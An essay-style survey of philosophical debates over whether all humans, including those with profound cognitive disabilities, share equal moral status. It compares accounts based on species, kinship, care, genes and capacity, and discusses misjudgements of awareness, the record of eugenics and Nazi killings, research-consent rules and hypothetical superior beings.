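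The tie of birth covers all humans, however limited their minds. It gives us no reason to treat animals as equals, but Scanlon leaves open whether animals could also have trustees. If they could, trusteeship would not by itself distinguish Ben's moral status from a chimpanzee's.

The tie also gives reasons only to those who share it. As McMahan points out, an intelligent and morally sensitive Martian is not related to Ben, so it would have to spare him mainly out of respect for people like his sister. Likewise, humans would have no tie of birth to a Martian infant who would never be able to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that such ties give particular people reasons to protect someone, whereas moral status is supposed to give reasons to every moral agent.

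A defender could accept this, because there are no Martians and everyone in a position to wrong Ben is human. In practice he would be as safe as Ada. But only his relatives would owe him respect, even if they include all of humanity, whereas anyone at all would owe it to Ada. People who believe that Ben matters as much as Ada in his own right will find this disappointing.

*Slandering Speciesism*, a defence of human kinship, partly avoids the problem. It holds that if some members of another species could contract with us and make claims on us, we would also have to accept all members of that species as equals. The Martian infant would then be our equal, and if Martians followed the same rule, Ben would be theirs. But the rule bases individuals' status on what other members of their species can do, so it faces McMahan's objection to species norms.

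It is also unclear whether such a distant tie matters. McMahan compares loyalty to the species with loyalty to a race. He points out that a nation's members may at least share values, but Ben cannot share ours any more than an animal can.

In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, McMahan adds that being human does not engage our pride or shape our sense of who we are, since it hardly distinguishes us from anyone. One reply is that we have nobody to compare ourselves with. Robert Nozick observed that no one boasts of having an opposable thumb, but people might feel their kinship keenly if they met another advanced species. They probably would, but people can also feel strong loyalty to a race, so the strength of the feeling does not make it a good reason. Some people might also feel closer to a Martian who talked with them than to a human infant who never responded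 to them.

### "Human being" as a moral concept

Cora Diamond, Stephen Mulhall and Bernard Williams think it is a mistake to look for some fact about humans that justifies their status. Their views differ, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them all humanists. According to Diamond, learning what a human being is includes learning how to treat one, for example that humans are to be given names and are not to be eaten even when they are dead. People don't work out that they shouldn't eat someone by first identifying that person as a member of a biological species.

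*On the very idea of criteria for personhood* similarly argues that we normally identify someone as a person before we look for properties such as self-consciousness, and that philosophers have mistaken parts of an ideal of personhood for a test of who is a person.

Mulhall sees Ben as a fellow creature, exposed to the same "shocks and ills" as everyone else. Being unable to share fully in human life is a grave misfortune, but it does not lower his status. This view covers anyone we recognise as a human being. It lets us criticise how we treat animals, but only by drawing on our existing practices. Someone might argue, for instance, that people who name and mourn their dogs should be uneasy about how they treat pigs.

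The worry about slave owners arises here too, since their society could also have taught its children a concept of who counts. Replying to another philosopher in *On the Relevance of Marginal Humans*, Pluhar explains that the comparison between speciesism and racism is meant to show that people should not treat beings differently if they regard them as morally similar. Nobody meant the comparison to hold in every respect. Humanists can say that they do not regard Ben and a chimpanzee as morally similar, because only Ben is human. That makes them consistent, but a slave owner who sincerely believed that black and white people were morally different was consistent too.

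Williams tries to show that the two attitudes are different in kind. The universe has no point of view from which to rank its inhabitants, so humans can judge only by their own values, including the importance they give to rationality. People also readily accept "he's a human being" as a reason for rescuing a stranger, but even committed racists seldom offer "he's white" as a reason by itself and usually add a claim about intelligence or character. People who argue against racism also often appeal to our common humanity.

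This shows that humanity and race play different roles in how people reason, but that may simply be because nobody has to defend favouring humans to the animals themselves. Williams himself observes that humans never have to deal with another creature that can answer back, and without such a challenge they have little need to invent excuses for the preference. Human values also need not favour humans, since compassion for animals is a human value too.

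The boundary of the concept "human being" is also unclear. Some humanists deny that a newly fertilised embryo is a human being in the moral sense, while others think it is one. If they understand the concept equally well and still disagree, they cannot settle the question by appealing to the concept alone. Ben is a much easier case, because nearly everyone who meets him will see him as a human being. But the same uncertainty could arise about an anencephalic infant or a humanlike being from a laboratory. It is also unclear whether Diamond and Mulhall would require an intelligent Martian to respect Ada. Williams allows that humans and Martians might recognise one another as equals, although each could reasonably favour their own side somewhat.

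### Relationships and care

Eva Kittay, whose child has a severe cognitive disability, argues that everyone is some mother's child and should be treated accordingly. Parents cannot care for a child alone, because they need doctors, teachers and neighbours who also believe their child matters. So anyone who respects the bond between parents and children must accept some responsibility for all children, especially those whose parents are not there to look after them.

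Curtis and Vehmas, who used Moore's argument to defend human equality, develop this idea into a theory of where Ben's status comes from. In *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status* (Vehmas and Curtis 2017), they argue that relationships can bestow a worth on someone that everybody must respect. They compare a great painting with an atom-for-atom copy. They argue that the original is more valuable because of who made it, whoever is judging. They also think that a castaway alone on an island should treat a dead body with respect because of the person whose body it was.

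Vehmas and Curtis think that most people with profound intellectual disabilities are persons. They argue that the rest have equal worth because they were born to humans and a human community brings them up, cares for them and treats them as human. On their view, even a Martian would have to respect this worth, which is an advantage over Scanlon's account. But a community cannot care for a being that has no experiences, so they accept that anencephalic infants are worth less than most animals.

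Neither analogy fits Ben very well, because he can suffer and enjoy things and so already has claims of his own. Damaging a painting does not wrong the painting, and respect for a dead body seems to be owed to the person who has died. If Ben's worth were like that, we would owe his protection to his family or community instead of to him. Being someone's child more plausibly strengthens his claims than creates his worth.

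The view is hardest to defend in the case of a person nobody loves. Suppose Cara's parents abandon her at birth, and the staff of an institution feed her but otherwise ignore her. Vehmas and Curtis can say that she doesn't need the love of particular people, because the whole community is responsible for her. But the community may neglect her too. McMahan's objection to Mulhall, that neglect cannot lower anyone's status, then also applies to this view.

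Vehmas and Curtis could reply that the community ought to care for Cara. But there must be some reason it ought to, and that reason would explain her status better than the care itself. Kittay's version handles this case better, because Cara is still some mother's child after her mother has left. However, it then relies more on her birth than on anyone's care, which brings it close to Scanlon's view.

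Pets create the opposite difficulty, since some people love their dogs more than other people love their children. Vehmas and Curtis answer that even devoted owners treat a dog as a dog, feeding it from a dish on the floor and throwing sticks for it. That is true of most dogs, but a family might bring up a chimpanzee almost as they would a child. If the chimpanzee still could not join the human community because of its species, then membership would depend on species, when it was supposed to depend on care.

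A social contract might protect Cara even if nobody loved her. In Rawls's version, people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Bauer and Svolba argue that these people would extend rights to anyone in whom they could recognise themselves. Ada can reflect that she might have been Cara, just as a pharaoh can reflect that he might have been born into a family of slaves. Bauer and Svolba think that Ada cannot recognise herself in a cat in this way, so the contract would give cats less than full status.

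But if Cara's condition is genetic, it is doubtful that Ada could have been born with it and still been Ada. The argument then depends on the same disputed claims about identity as modal personhood does. Ada might still be able to imagine being Cara, but many people believe they can also imagine being a dog, so this kind of imagining does not clearly separate humans from other animals.

### Liao's genetic account

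S. Matthew Liao (2008), in *The Basis of Human Moral Status*, proposes that individuals have rights if they have the genetic basis for moral agency, which nearly every human has. Grau (2010), in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account*, explains that the relevant genes must be active and working together in the organism, but don't ever have to produce a moral agent. On this account, Ben has rights because his brain injury left his genes intact.

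Liao thinks that most people with genetic conditions qualify too. In some single-gene disorders, amino acids build up and poison the developing brain, but a special diet begun soon after birth can allow normal development. He takes this as evidence that people with these disorders have the genes for moral agency, and that the disorder stops those genes from having their usual effect. The account also includes embryos and probably most anencephalic infants. Someone who accepts the account and wants to defend abortion would have to argue that a woman may withdraw her body's support from a being with rights. An ordinary turtle lacks the genes, so on this account a rescuer who can save only one should choose a human over a turtle.

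Grau objects to Liao's account with the story of Betsy, who will never be a moral agent because of radiation. Doctors first assure her parents that she has all the genes for moral agency, although other damage prevents them from working. Months later they discover that they mixed up the test results and that Betsy is missing one of these genes. Nothing about her mind or her future has changed, but on Liao's account she may no longer have rights.

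Grau also imagines a cabbage that has the right genes, properly integrated, but is damaged so that it can never be conscious. Liao's account seems to give this cabbage rights that a great ape may lack. Grau suspects the account goes wrong because the genes are valuable only for what they normally produce. This seems to be the most serious objection, since it is hard to see what value the genes have when they cannot produce a moral agent.

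Liao (2012), in *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, denies that Grau's objections undermine his account, and criticises Grau for being willing to base rights on species. Liao could reply that he never said the genes were necessary for having rights, so Betsy might have rights for some other reason. But Grau points out that this other reason might apply to everyone else too, which would make the genes redundant.

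### The capacity to be brought up as a person

Tannenbaum and Jaworska (2014) argue that a baby has a higher status than a dog with a similar mind because only the baby can take part in a relationship in which someone is bringing it up to be a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a novice pianist who picks out a few notes. Because the pupil is learning, we can see this as an incomplete form of playing the piano and not just as playing it badly. Likewise, when a baby and its mother take turns smiling, the baby is incompletely following a rule, which is an early form of reasoning.

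This makes sense only if the carer can reasonably have the goal of helping the other become a person, and the activity is a feasible step towards that goal. Ben will never reach it, but his carers should want him to flourish, and full human flourishing includes reasoning. They can therefore use the goal as a standard for choosing the next best thing he can achieve. A dog can flourish without reasoning, so its owner has no cause to apply this standard.

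On this account, status depends on the capacity to take part, so Cara would keep hers even if nobody raised her, just as someone can be able to play squash without having a partner. But the account leaves out humans who have some experiences but could never imitate such activities in any form. It also shows only that Ben has a higher status than a dog, because Tannenbaum and Jaworska do not establish that an incomplete capacity gives him full status.

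In *The Problem with Person-Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*, Timmerman and Fischer (2019) argue that whether these accounts succeed depends on what it means to flourish. They imagine Anomaly, a girl who has human parents but whose own DNA has mutated so much that she is the first member of a new species. She looks and behaves like a human child with a cognitive disability. If flourishing depends on what is good for normal members of one's species, Anomaly would have a lower status than a human child with the same mind, because reasoning is not part of flourishing for her kind.

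Tannenbaum and Jaworska could count Anomaly as human because of how she looks, but appearance is a poor basis for moral status. If they instead counted her as human because of who her parents are, a puppy that somehow had a human mother would be human too.

If flourishing instead depends on the highest capacities that someone's genes ever made possible, then Ben, whose disability resulted from an injury, could have a higher status than Cara, whose disability is genetic. Tannenbaum and Jaworska accept this kind of difference if that theory is correct. Timmerman and Fischer reply with the case of a puppy called Briefly. A scientist alters his genes so that he could become a person, but soon reverses the procedure. It is hard to believe that this short-lived potential raises Briefly's status for the rest of his life, so it is unclear why Ben's lost potential should raise his.

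### Comparing the costs

The accounts have different implications for particular individuals. The last column of the table concerns respect for Ben himself, apart from any the Martian owes his family.

| Ground of status | Ben (brain injury) | Cara (genetic condition) | Anencephalic infant | Must a Martian respect Ben as much as Ada? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational kind | Full | Full | Full | Yes |
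| Tie of birth | Full | Full | Full | No |
| Concept of a human being | Full | Full | Unclear | Unclear |
| Bestowment | Full, if a community takes him in | Full, if a community takes her in | Lower than most animals | Yes |
| Genetic basis for agency | Has rights | Depends on which genes are missing | Usually has rights | Yes |
| Capacity to be brought up as a person | Raised, if he can take part | Depends on the theory of flourishing | Not raised | Only if his raised status is full |
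| Own higher capacities (graded view) | Lower | Lower | None | No |

None of these accounts includes every human on the basis of something that would obviously matter to the individual. Those that include everyone rely on facts that don't affect what a human can feel or do, and those that require some experience or activity leave some humans out.

But the graded view has serious problems of its own. Kumar (2008), in *Permissible Killing and the Irrelevance of Being Human*, notes that McMahan's version implies it may be permissible to kill a healthy orphaned infant with no living relatives and use its organs to save ten other children. Many people would think this refutes the theory. The graded view also faces the problem that ordinary adults vary in their capacities.

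Accounts that ground status in species or birth need no threshold on a scale of ability, because Ada, Ben and Dan are equally human. The accounts lose this advantage if a person's own capacities also raise their status, because Ada would then have two grounds for it and Ben only one. A defender would have to say that either ground gives full status and that having both adds nothing.

Critics also complain that an account with two separate grounds lacks unity, but this seems a minor fault. People can acquire a duty by making a promise or by causing an injury, and few people think that one of these must be a form of the other.

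The graded view has strange results for people who are alive now, while many of its rivals' strange results concern Martians, Superchimps and cabbages. That is a reason to prefer the rivals when deciding how to treat Ben, but a weaker reason to think them true, because the imaginary cases test whether species or birth matters. If it doesn't, and people rely on it to justify using animals, the mistake harms actual animals.

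McMahan, in *Challenges to Human Equality*, distinguishes the problem of explaining how all humans can be equals from the problem of finding an intrinsic difference between all humans and all animals. Someone could solve the first by appealing to birth or care and still think that chimpanzees deserve far better treatment than they get. They would have to justify giving the last dose of a medicine to a human instead of to a chimpanzee with a better mind, but that is much easier to defend than experimenting on the chimpanzee on the grounds that it isn't human.

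## Misjudgement, abuse and the case for protecting everyone

Even if killing Ben were less wrong than killing Ada, someone would have to decide which humans are like Ben. They would have to judge a person's mind from the outside, often by how the person moves or answers. Doctors and officials have made such judgements many times, and their record is bad enough that someone could accept the graded view in theory and still want law and medicine to ignore it.

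### People who seem unaware

Some people with severe brain injuries are awake but do not respond to anyone. In 2006, researchers asked a young woman whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative to imagine playing tennis, and a scanner showed brain activity like that of healthy volunteers. Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus on covert awareness*, describe this case and a later study of 54 patients. Five of those patients could do such tasks, and one used them to answer yes-or-no questions about his life. The paper adds that doctors who lack sensitive ways of assessing consciousness may misdiagnose nearly 40 per cent of cases.

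*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien et al., 2024) covers 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands. Brain scans or electrical recordings suggested that 60 of them, a quarter, were following instructions in their heads. Earlier reviews had put the figure at 14 to 17 per cent. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group involved in the study, warns that a quarter may not be the general rate, because many families had heard about the research and volunteered. The researchers also tested 112 patients who could visibly follow commands, and only 38 per cent of them passed, so a patient who fails the test may still be aware.

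The tests can also indicate awareness where there is none. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) applied ten published methods of analysing the brain's electrical activity to recordings from patients whom nobody had asked to do anything. Three methods detected "responses" in 14 to 23 per cent of these patients, and the other seven in 7 per cent or fewer. With one method, repeating the test raised the share of patients who seemed to respond at least once from 14 per cent after one run to 63 per cent after seven.

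This does not show that the patients in earlier studies were unaware, because those researchers did give commands. Some of the errors can also be corrected. After Gorenshtein and colleagues changed one calculation in the worst of the three methods, it gave false results for fewer than 1 per cent of new patients and still detected 93 per cent of sessions in which stroke patients were imagining movements. But a family or court told only that a patient "passed" or "failed" learns much less than it seems.

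Most of these patients had ordinary minds before they were injured, so the graded view is not about them. The studies are relevant to Ben's case because they undermine an inference that people also make about him, that someone who does not respond does not think.

### People who cannot speak or point

Children with cerebral palsy, a movement disorder caused by an early brain injury, are a closer comparison. Some of them cannot speak or use their hands, and British tests of early language require one or the other. Pennington, Potts and colleagues (2025), in *The UK C‐BiLLT*, give the example of asking a child to put a teddy in a box. A child who can answer only by looking can look at the teddy and the box, but cannot show whether they understood "in" rather than "under".

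Singh, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-tracking as a measure of receptive vocabulary in non-verbal children*, gave 15 Malaysian children with cerebral palsy the same 40-question vocabulary test twice, once in the usual way and once with a camera that followed their eyes. The children had severe physical disabilities and spoke five words at most. Two of them scored 0 on the usual test but 36 and 34 with the camera, both above the average for six-year-olds without disabilities. Anyone who trusted the first result would have thought these two understood almost nothing.

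Five children scored lower with the camera, one of them falling from 23 to 5, and there was no significant difference overall. The researchers had to exclude five others who did not look at the screen steadily enough for the equipment to work. This is a general difficulty for the graded view, because the people whose minds are hardest to test are often the ones it would rank lowest.

People also overestimate what others understand. *Exploring Concepts of Understanding in the Working Practice* (Bunning, Buell and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies from around 2000 in which staff in residential homes and day services did this with people with intellectual disabilities. So we can't assume that everyone whose capacity is in doubt is more capable than they seem. But if status depends on capacity, overestimating Ben gives him more protection than the theory requires, whereas underestimating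 a person may take away her protection from being killed.

Pain is easy to miss too. Frey, McMahan and Singer all hold that Ben's pain matters as much as anyone's, but this helps him only if others notice it. According to the systematic review *Investigating pain-related medication use and contribution to polypharmacy*, carers and health workers under-recognise pain in adults with intellectual disabilities, and carers worry about missing it. If a nurse rates Ben's pain as 5 when it is 10, and a theory then halves its weight because of his status, it will count as 2.5.

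### How low expectations confirm themselves

A wrong judgement about a mind can produce evidence that seems to support it. If adults assume that a child cannot understand them, they talk to the child less and teach less. The child then learns less, and the adults conclude that they were right. *A validation and acceptability study of cognitive testing* describes this risk for children with a form of cerebral palsy in which severe problems with movement and speech can hide a child's abilities.

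Intensive care provides a more extreme example, because patients usually die when doctors withdraw treatment. Doctors may stop treatment because they expect a patient never to recover, and the death then looks like proof that such patients do not recover. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) investigated how often such patients might have recovered. They asked 38 experts to review the records of 1,431 comatose patients who had died, most of them after doctors withdrew treatment because they expected a poor outcome. Three or four experts discussed each case, then separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

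In 913 cases, at least one expert put that chance at 1 per cent or more, but all the experts did so in only 227. In 988 cases, they all put it below 5 per cent. So most of the patients probably had little hope, but the experts often disagreed about which patients had none. Nobody can check their estimates, because the patients are dead.

Other evidence suggests that doctors are sometimes too pessimistic. *Neurological Outcome Beyond the ICU in Patients with Severe Acute Brain Injury* describes a study that compared patients whose treatment had stopped with similar patients whose treatment continued. The study suggested that a substantial proportion of those who died might have lived and become partly independent within a year. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review, mentions patients who recovered well after doctors delayed withdrawing treatment solely to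 allow organ donation.

High expectations may also be self-fulfilling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people respond to anyone who looks human with speech, touch and facial expressions, which they use much less with animals. This attention may help someone who cannot respond at first learn to do so. Relatives and professionals report that the longer they spend with someone who seemed unable to communicate, the more they can tell about that person's wishes and moods. Some of this may be wishful thinking, since care staff have often overestimated people's understanding. But if attention helps even some people develop, a judgement made before anyone has tried it is very weak evidence of what a person could learn to do.

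### The record of ranking people

The worst case is the Nazi killing programme. In 1920 Karl Binding, a lawyer, and Alfred Hoche, a psychiatrist, published a defence of killing people with severe mental disabilities, whose mental level they equated with that of lower animals. Under the Nazis, doctors and nurses murdered disabled children by overdose or starvation. They began with infants and toddlers and later included teenagers up to 17. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi "Euthanasia" Program* gives a conservative estimate of at least 10,000 child victims.

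From the autumn of 1939 the regime also set up six gassing centres for patients whom doctors had selected from clinics. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, about 70,000 German and Austrian patients had died by 24 August 1941, when Hitler ordered an end to these killings after growing public criticism. But the killing continued in secret, and historians estimate that the whole programme killed 250,000 people.

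In the United States, surgeons sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, which aimed to stop supposedly unfit people from having children. Most of the operations took place before the 1960s in institutions for people with mental illnesses or intellectual disabilities, according to Stern's *When California Sterilized 20,000 of Its Citizens* (2016). The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in Buck v. Bell in 1927, by eight votes to one. By 1932, 28 states had such laws, and American Heritage reports that the average rose from 230 operations a year to almost 2,300. California sterilised more than 20,000 patients, nearly as many as the next four states together, according to Wellerstein's *States of Eugenics*.

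Buck v. Bell rested on a misjudgement. Virginia's lawyers argued that Carrie Buck, her mother and her baby daughter were all mentally deficient. The legal historian Paul Lombardo later found that Buck had made normal progress at school and that her daughter had made the honour roll.

At Willowbrook, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities, researchers in the 1950s and 1960s deliberately infected new residents with hepatitis. They argued that the children would probably have caught it there anyway. O'Brien (2003), in *People with Cognitive Disabilities*, quotes a medical journal editorial praising this "judicious use of human beings". The parents had consented, but for a time the institution was too full to admit children outside the studies, so some parents could get a place for their child only by consenting.

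O'Brien, who writes for social workers, thinks that likening disabled people to animals helped make such treatment acceptable. In 1873 the psychiatrist Henry Maudsley wrote that some people's brains had stopped developing at or below the level of an orangutan's. Charles Davenport, who led the American eugenics movement, said in 1912 that some people were less intelligent than many apes. An American eugenicist who observed a Nazi sterilisation court thought one man a good candidate for sterilisation partly because he looked like an ape. O'Brien fears that the argument from marginal cases will have a similar effect, whatever its defenders intend, though he says he isn't calling animal advocates Nazis.

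Much of this history concerns people who would have full status on any version of the graded view discussed so far. Most of the people American surgeons sterilised had mild disabilities or, like Buck, none. The Nazis also killed people with physical disabilities and mental illnesses, and their reasons had as much to do with heredity and race as with the victims' capacities. On McMahan's theory, murdering a person with schizophrenia is as wrong as murdering Ada. The record therefore does not show that the graded view is false.

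It is also hard to tell how much the comparisons with animals contributed. Officials who already wanted to get rid of disabled people may have used the comparisons as an excuse. The comparison is most dangerous where people treat animals badly. In a society that treated apes as McMahan and Singer would like, the claim that someone is no more intelligent than an ape would be a poor reason to hurt them.

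Still, this history is evidence against putting the graded view into practice. In each case the people who ranked others gained from ranking them low, through benefits such as lower public spending or a convenient supply of research subjects. They also drew the line far higher than any philosopher in this debate would, and the people below it could do little to object. Willowbrook comes closest to what Frey had in mind, because the researchers were trying to cure a disease and believed that they were doing little harm. Frey would have required them to show that the benefits were great enough and that their subjects had a lower quality of life than the available animals, but they might easily have persuaded themselves of both.

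### The slippery slope

If rankings tend to spread in this way, even people who care only about themselves and their families have a reason to oppose them. Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who denies that animals have moral standing, used this idea to defend equal rights for humans in *The Animals Issue* (1992). In his view, morality consists of the rules that rational agents would agree to live by. They would make these rules mainly to protect one another, so at first sight neither Ben nor a dog would have any rights.

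Carruthers thinks rational agents choosing moral rules would give rights to every human, including those who cannot reason. No sharp line separates adults who can reason from those who cannot, so if people could deny rights to some humans for reasoning too poorly, they would be tempted to deny rights to others who were inconvenient. The same danger does not arise with animals, because everyone can tell a human from a dog. Carruthers also argues that rules excluding some humans would be unstable, because people love their children and ageing parents whatever their mental abilities and would not keep obeying rules that let others kill them.

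Julia Tanner (2009), in *The Argument from Marginal Cases and the Slippery Slope Objection*, replies that this does not give such humans the moral status Carruthers wants for them. He wants Ben to count for his own sake, as Ada does. But the slippery slope endangers people like Ada, so it explains only why protecting Ben is good for them. Similarly, a town might ban picking flowers in the park because some people would go on to damage the trees, but this would not show that the flowers have rights.

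Tanner's objection seems right, and it also applies to the argument from stability, which protects Ben because his sister would not tolerate losing him. But people who only want a reason not to rank humans in practice can accept the objection and still use the slippery slope argument. For them, it matters more whether the slope is real.

The evidence on whether such lines hold is mixed. The Nazi programme to kill disabled children expanded from toddlers to teenagers within a few years, but the people in charge of it were eager to kill. Many countries allow doctors to take organs from people whose brains have permanently stopped working, and this has not led to doctors taking organs from people with dementia. That line may hold because brain death is relatively easy to define and test for. A line between persons and other conscious humans would be much harder to test for, so people could more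 easily move it without anyone noticing.

Speaking of Research argues that a driver who sees a child and a squirrel in the road has no time to assess their minds and has to go by species. Lack of time is a good reason for drivers to follow this rule, but it doesn't apply to researchers, who have months to choose a subject.

### A presumption that nobody may rebut

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes a way to act on these worries without settling what moral status depends on. The law and ordinary morality could adopt an irrebuttable presumption that every human has full moral status, which no evidence about a particular person could overturn. English criminal law similarly presumes that a child under ten cannot commit a crime, so a court will not hear evidence that a particular nine-year-old knew what she was doing.

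An example with invented numbers shows the attraction of protecting everyone. Suppose that officials assess 1,000 people, of whom 100 lack the capacities that make someone a person, and that they are right 95 per cent of the time about both groups. They will correctly give a lower status to 95 people and wrongly give it to 45 of the other 900. Although the test sounds accurate, almost a third of the people who lose protection will be persons.

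This argument weakens as tests become more accurate. If a new test were right 99.9 per cent of the time, only about one in a hundred of those who lost protection would be a person. If avoiding mistakes were the only reason for the presumption, the risk would at some point become small enough to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that taking full status away from these humans would then count as moral progress.

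It therefore gives the further reason that treating people as members of the moral community makes them more likely to become able to take part in it. Better tests of what Ben can do now would not remove this reason, because it concerns what he might learn to do if others expected it of him. But a test that reliably predicted who would never respond would remove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that this version leaves out infants with anencephaly and perhaps some other humans.

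Someone might also ask for a similar presumption for chimpanzees, whose minds are hard to judge as well. O'Brien complains that animal advocates are inconsistent because they judge humans one by one but ask for rights for all great apes, including any that are much less capable than the rest. His comparison could equally suggest that presumptions by species are sensible for both humans and apes. One can fairly reply that an ape is less likely than a human to have an unnoticed capacity for speech or moral reasoning, but this would still justify some presumption for apes, though a weaker one.

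Frey and Kagan can both accept equal legal protection for humans on these grounds. Frey already thought that side effects might rule out experiments on humans, and the risk of choosing the wrong subjects is a better reason than public outrage because it remains after the outrage fades. Kagan could go further and use his practical realism to argue that Ben actually has full moral status, not only equal legal protection.

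Accepting the presumption would also give Frey's opponents a reason to use animals in research rather than humans like Ben, without assuming that every human life has more value than an animal's. This is part of what he said they lacked. The reason doesn't support using the animals, though, and it is weak for an infant with anencephaly, because doctors can identify that condition with much more confidence.

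### What research rules now require

The rules for research on adults who cannot consent already give more protection to people with less capacity, which is the reverse of what Frey's argument recommends. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions unless evidence shows otherwise. If someone cannot decide, researchers may include them only in an approved study that concerns their own condition and would not work as well with people who can consent. The study must either offer a benefit in proportion to its burdens or seek knowledge about the condition at negligible risk. Researchers must consult someone who cares for the person, and must stop if the person seems to object. They must also assume that the person's interests outweigh those of science and society. Drug trials have separate rules.

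American federal rules are looser. They require consent from a legal representative and extra safeguards for people whose ability to decide is impaired, but they set no separate limit on risk for adults who cannot consent. Willowbrook is a reason to want such a limit, because the parents' consent did not protect the children there.

These rules spare a committee the hardest question, which is whether Ben is conscious of himself over time and how rich his life is. The committee instead has to find out whether he can understand and agree to a study, which is usually fairly clear. If he cannot agree, the English rules forbid a dangerous experiment that would not help him, however many other people it would save.

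### Precaution and equality

Many disabled people and their families find this kind of protection insulting. If the law protects Ben only because officials make mistakes, or because Ada might be next, it treats him as less than her equal, as someone it would be permissible to sacrifice if we could be sure we had the right person.

Harriet McBryde Johnson, a disability-rights lawyer with a muscle-wasting disease, debated Singer at Princeton in 2002 and described the visit in *Unspeakable Conversations* (2003). Singer holds that parents may sometimes end the life of a severely disabled newborn, and on his view Johnson's own parents might have been allowed to kill her. Johnson, who did not have a cognitive disability, objected that people without disabilities are bad at judging how good a disabled life is. Because her objection is about mistaken judgements, Singer could answer it by asking for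 better information.

But Johnson's view did not depend on the possibility of mistakes. Over dinner, Singer asked her whether it wouldn't be strange to go on caring for someone who was certainly unconscious and would certainly never wake. She answered that it could be beautiful if done right. Better brain scans would not affect that answer. The exchange shows how far apart the two sides are, since Johnson did not think care required proof of a mind that could benefit from it. Her answer does not establish that the unconscious person has full moral status, because caring for someone can be admirable without being owed to them.

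A defender of the graded view can reply that an insulting belief may still be true, and that equal protection matters more to Ben than the reason for it. Ben will never know the reason, but the people who look after him will. A law can stop a doctor from killing Ben, but it can't easily make her look for a fourth explanation of his crying when she has ruled out three, or keep talking to him after a year without a reply. If she believes that he is protected only as a precaution, she may give up sooner than she would with Ada.

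## What the debate implies for minds unlike ours

Every ranking so far has put adults like Ada at the top. But if her greater capacities give her a higher status than Ben, a being with far greater capacities than hers might outrank her. There may also be minds, such as those of computer programs, that surpass hers in some capacities and lack others entirely. People's views about such minds ought to be consistent with their views about Ben.

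### Beings who might outrank us

Kagan says anyone who believes in a hierarchy of moral status must be open to the possibility of "superior beings" with a higher status than ours. He finds this humbling but not unacceptable, and thinks we might have to add a few levels to his half dozen if we ever met such beings.

This is easier to accept in general than in a particular decision. Suppose a superior being has a status of 4 and a pain of 3, Ada has a status of 1 and a pain of 10, and a doctor has one dose of painkiller. If each pain is multiplied by the sufferer's status, the pains count as 12 and 10, so the doctor should treat the superior being. Most people in Ada's place would resent this. But if Ben has a status of 0.5, the doctor should by the same reasoning treat a pain of 6 in Ada before a pain of 10 in Ben, because those pains count as 6 and 5.

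In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) applies the idea to killing. He imagines genetically enhanced "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the most intelligent animals, and who live longer and can enjoy much more. Most people think it could be permissible to kill one innocent person if that were the only way to save enough others from murder. If the number required is about a thousand, McMahan finds it plausible that saving 950 supra-persons, or even 900, could justify killing one of us, but that killing one of them might require saving 1,100 or 2,000 of us.

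A unitarian could accept these numbers too, because McMahan supposes that supra-persons would lose more by dying. To test whether status matters, we would have to imagine supra-persons who would lose no more than Ada would. It is then much less obvious that killing one of them would be worse than killing Ada.

McMahan thinks that supra-persons could support either side of the argument about Ben. If we would be their equals despite the huge difference between our minds and theirs, then a similar difference between our minds and Ben's need not make him lower in status than we are. But if supra-persons are our equals and we are Ben's, then they are also Ben's equals, even though the gap between their minds and his is more than twice the gap between ours and those of the most intelligent animals. This would be unsurprising if status had nothing to do with mental capacity, but McMahan can't see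 what else could place us above simpler animals.

### Whether persons are already at the top

Allen Buchanan, a philosopher who writes about human enhancement, argued in 2009 that all persons have the same moral status, and doubted that anything could have a higher one. In a passage that McMahan quotes, he says that improving a person's reasoning would presumably produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". Ordinary adults already differ a good deal in how well they reason, and few people conclude that they differ in moral status.

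Buchanan bases the status of persons on their ability to give and respond to reasons. If we can reason with someone, we may not simply manipulate them, and it is hard to see what further ability could call for a different kind of respect. A critic might reply that responding to reasons comes in degrees. People expect a trained dog to come when called and a small child not to hit others, though neither is fully a moral agent. Beings who were almost never biased or weak-willed might see us similarly, as agents they could rely on only some of the time. Buchanan denies that even the cleverest dogs respond to reasons in the sense he means. He also thinks anyone who proposes a second threshold above ours should say where it is.

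McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that simply having more of the same abilities would not confer higher moral status. But improving old abilities can produce new ones, as self-consciousness presumably arose from abilities that other animals have. Supra-persons might have a kind of free will that humans only think they have. Or they might feel other people's experiences directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which could make them better moral agents than empathy makes us. McMahan also considers the possibility that there is only one threshold, with supra-persons, Ada and Ben all above it and every animal below, but he calls this "too congenial to be true".

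Eric Schwitzgebel makes a more abstract version of this suggestion in *Superhuman Moral Standing*. A sea turtle could never understand cryptocurrency, and there may be morally important capacities that we are equally unable to imagine. If moral standing depends on only one thing, such as pleasure, we can rule out such capacities. People who think it depends on several things have no clear reason to believe humans have all of them.

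None of this is evidence that a higher status exists, and McMahan concedes that his speculations prove nothing. His suspicion is still fair, because humans drew the line that puts humans at the top, and Ouyang's point about the bias of the powerful applies to that line.

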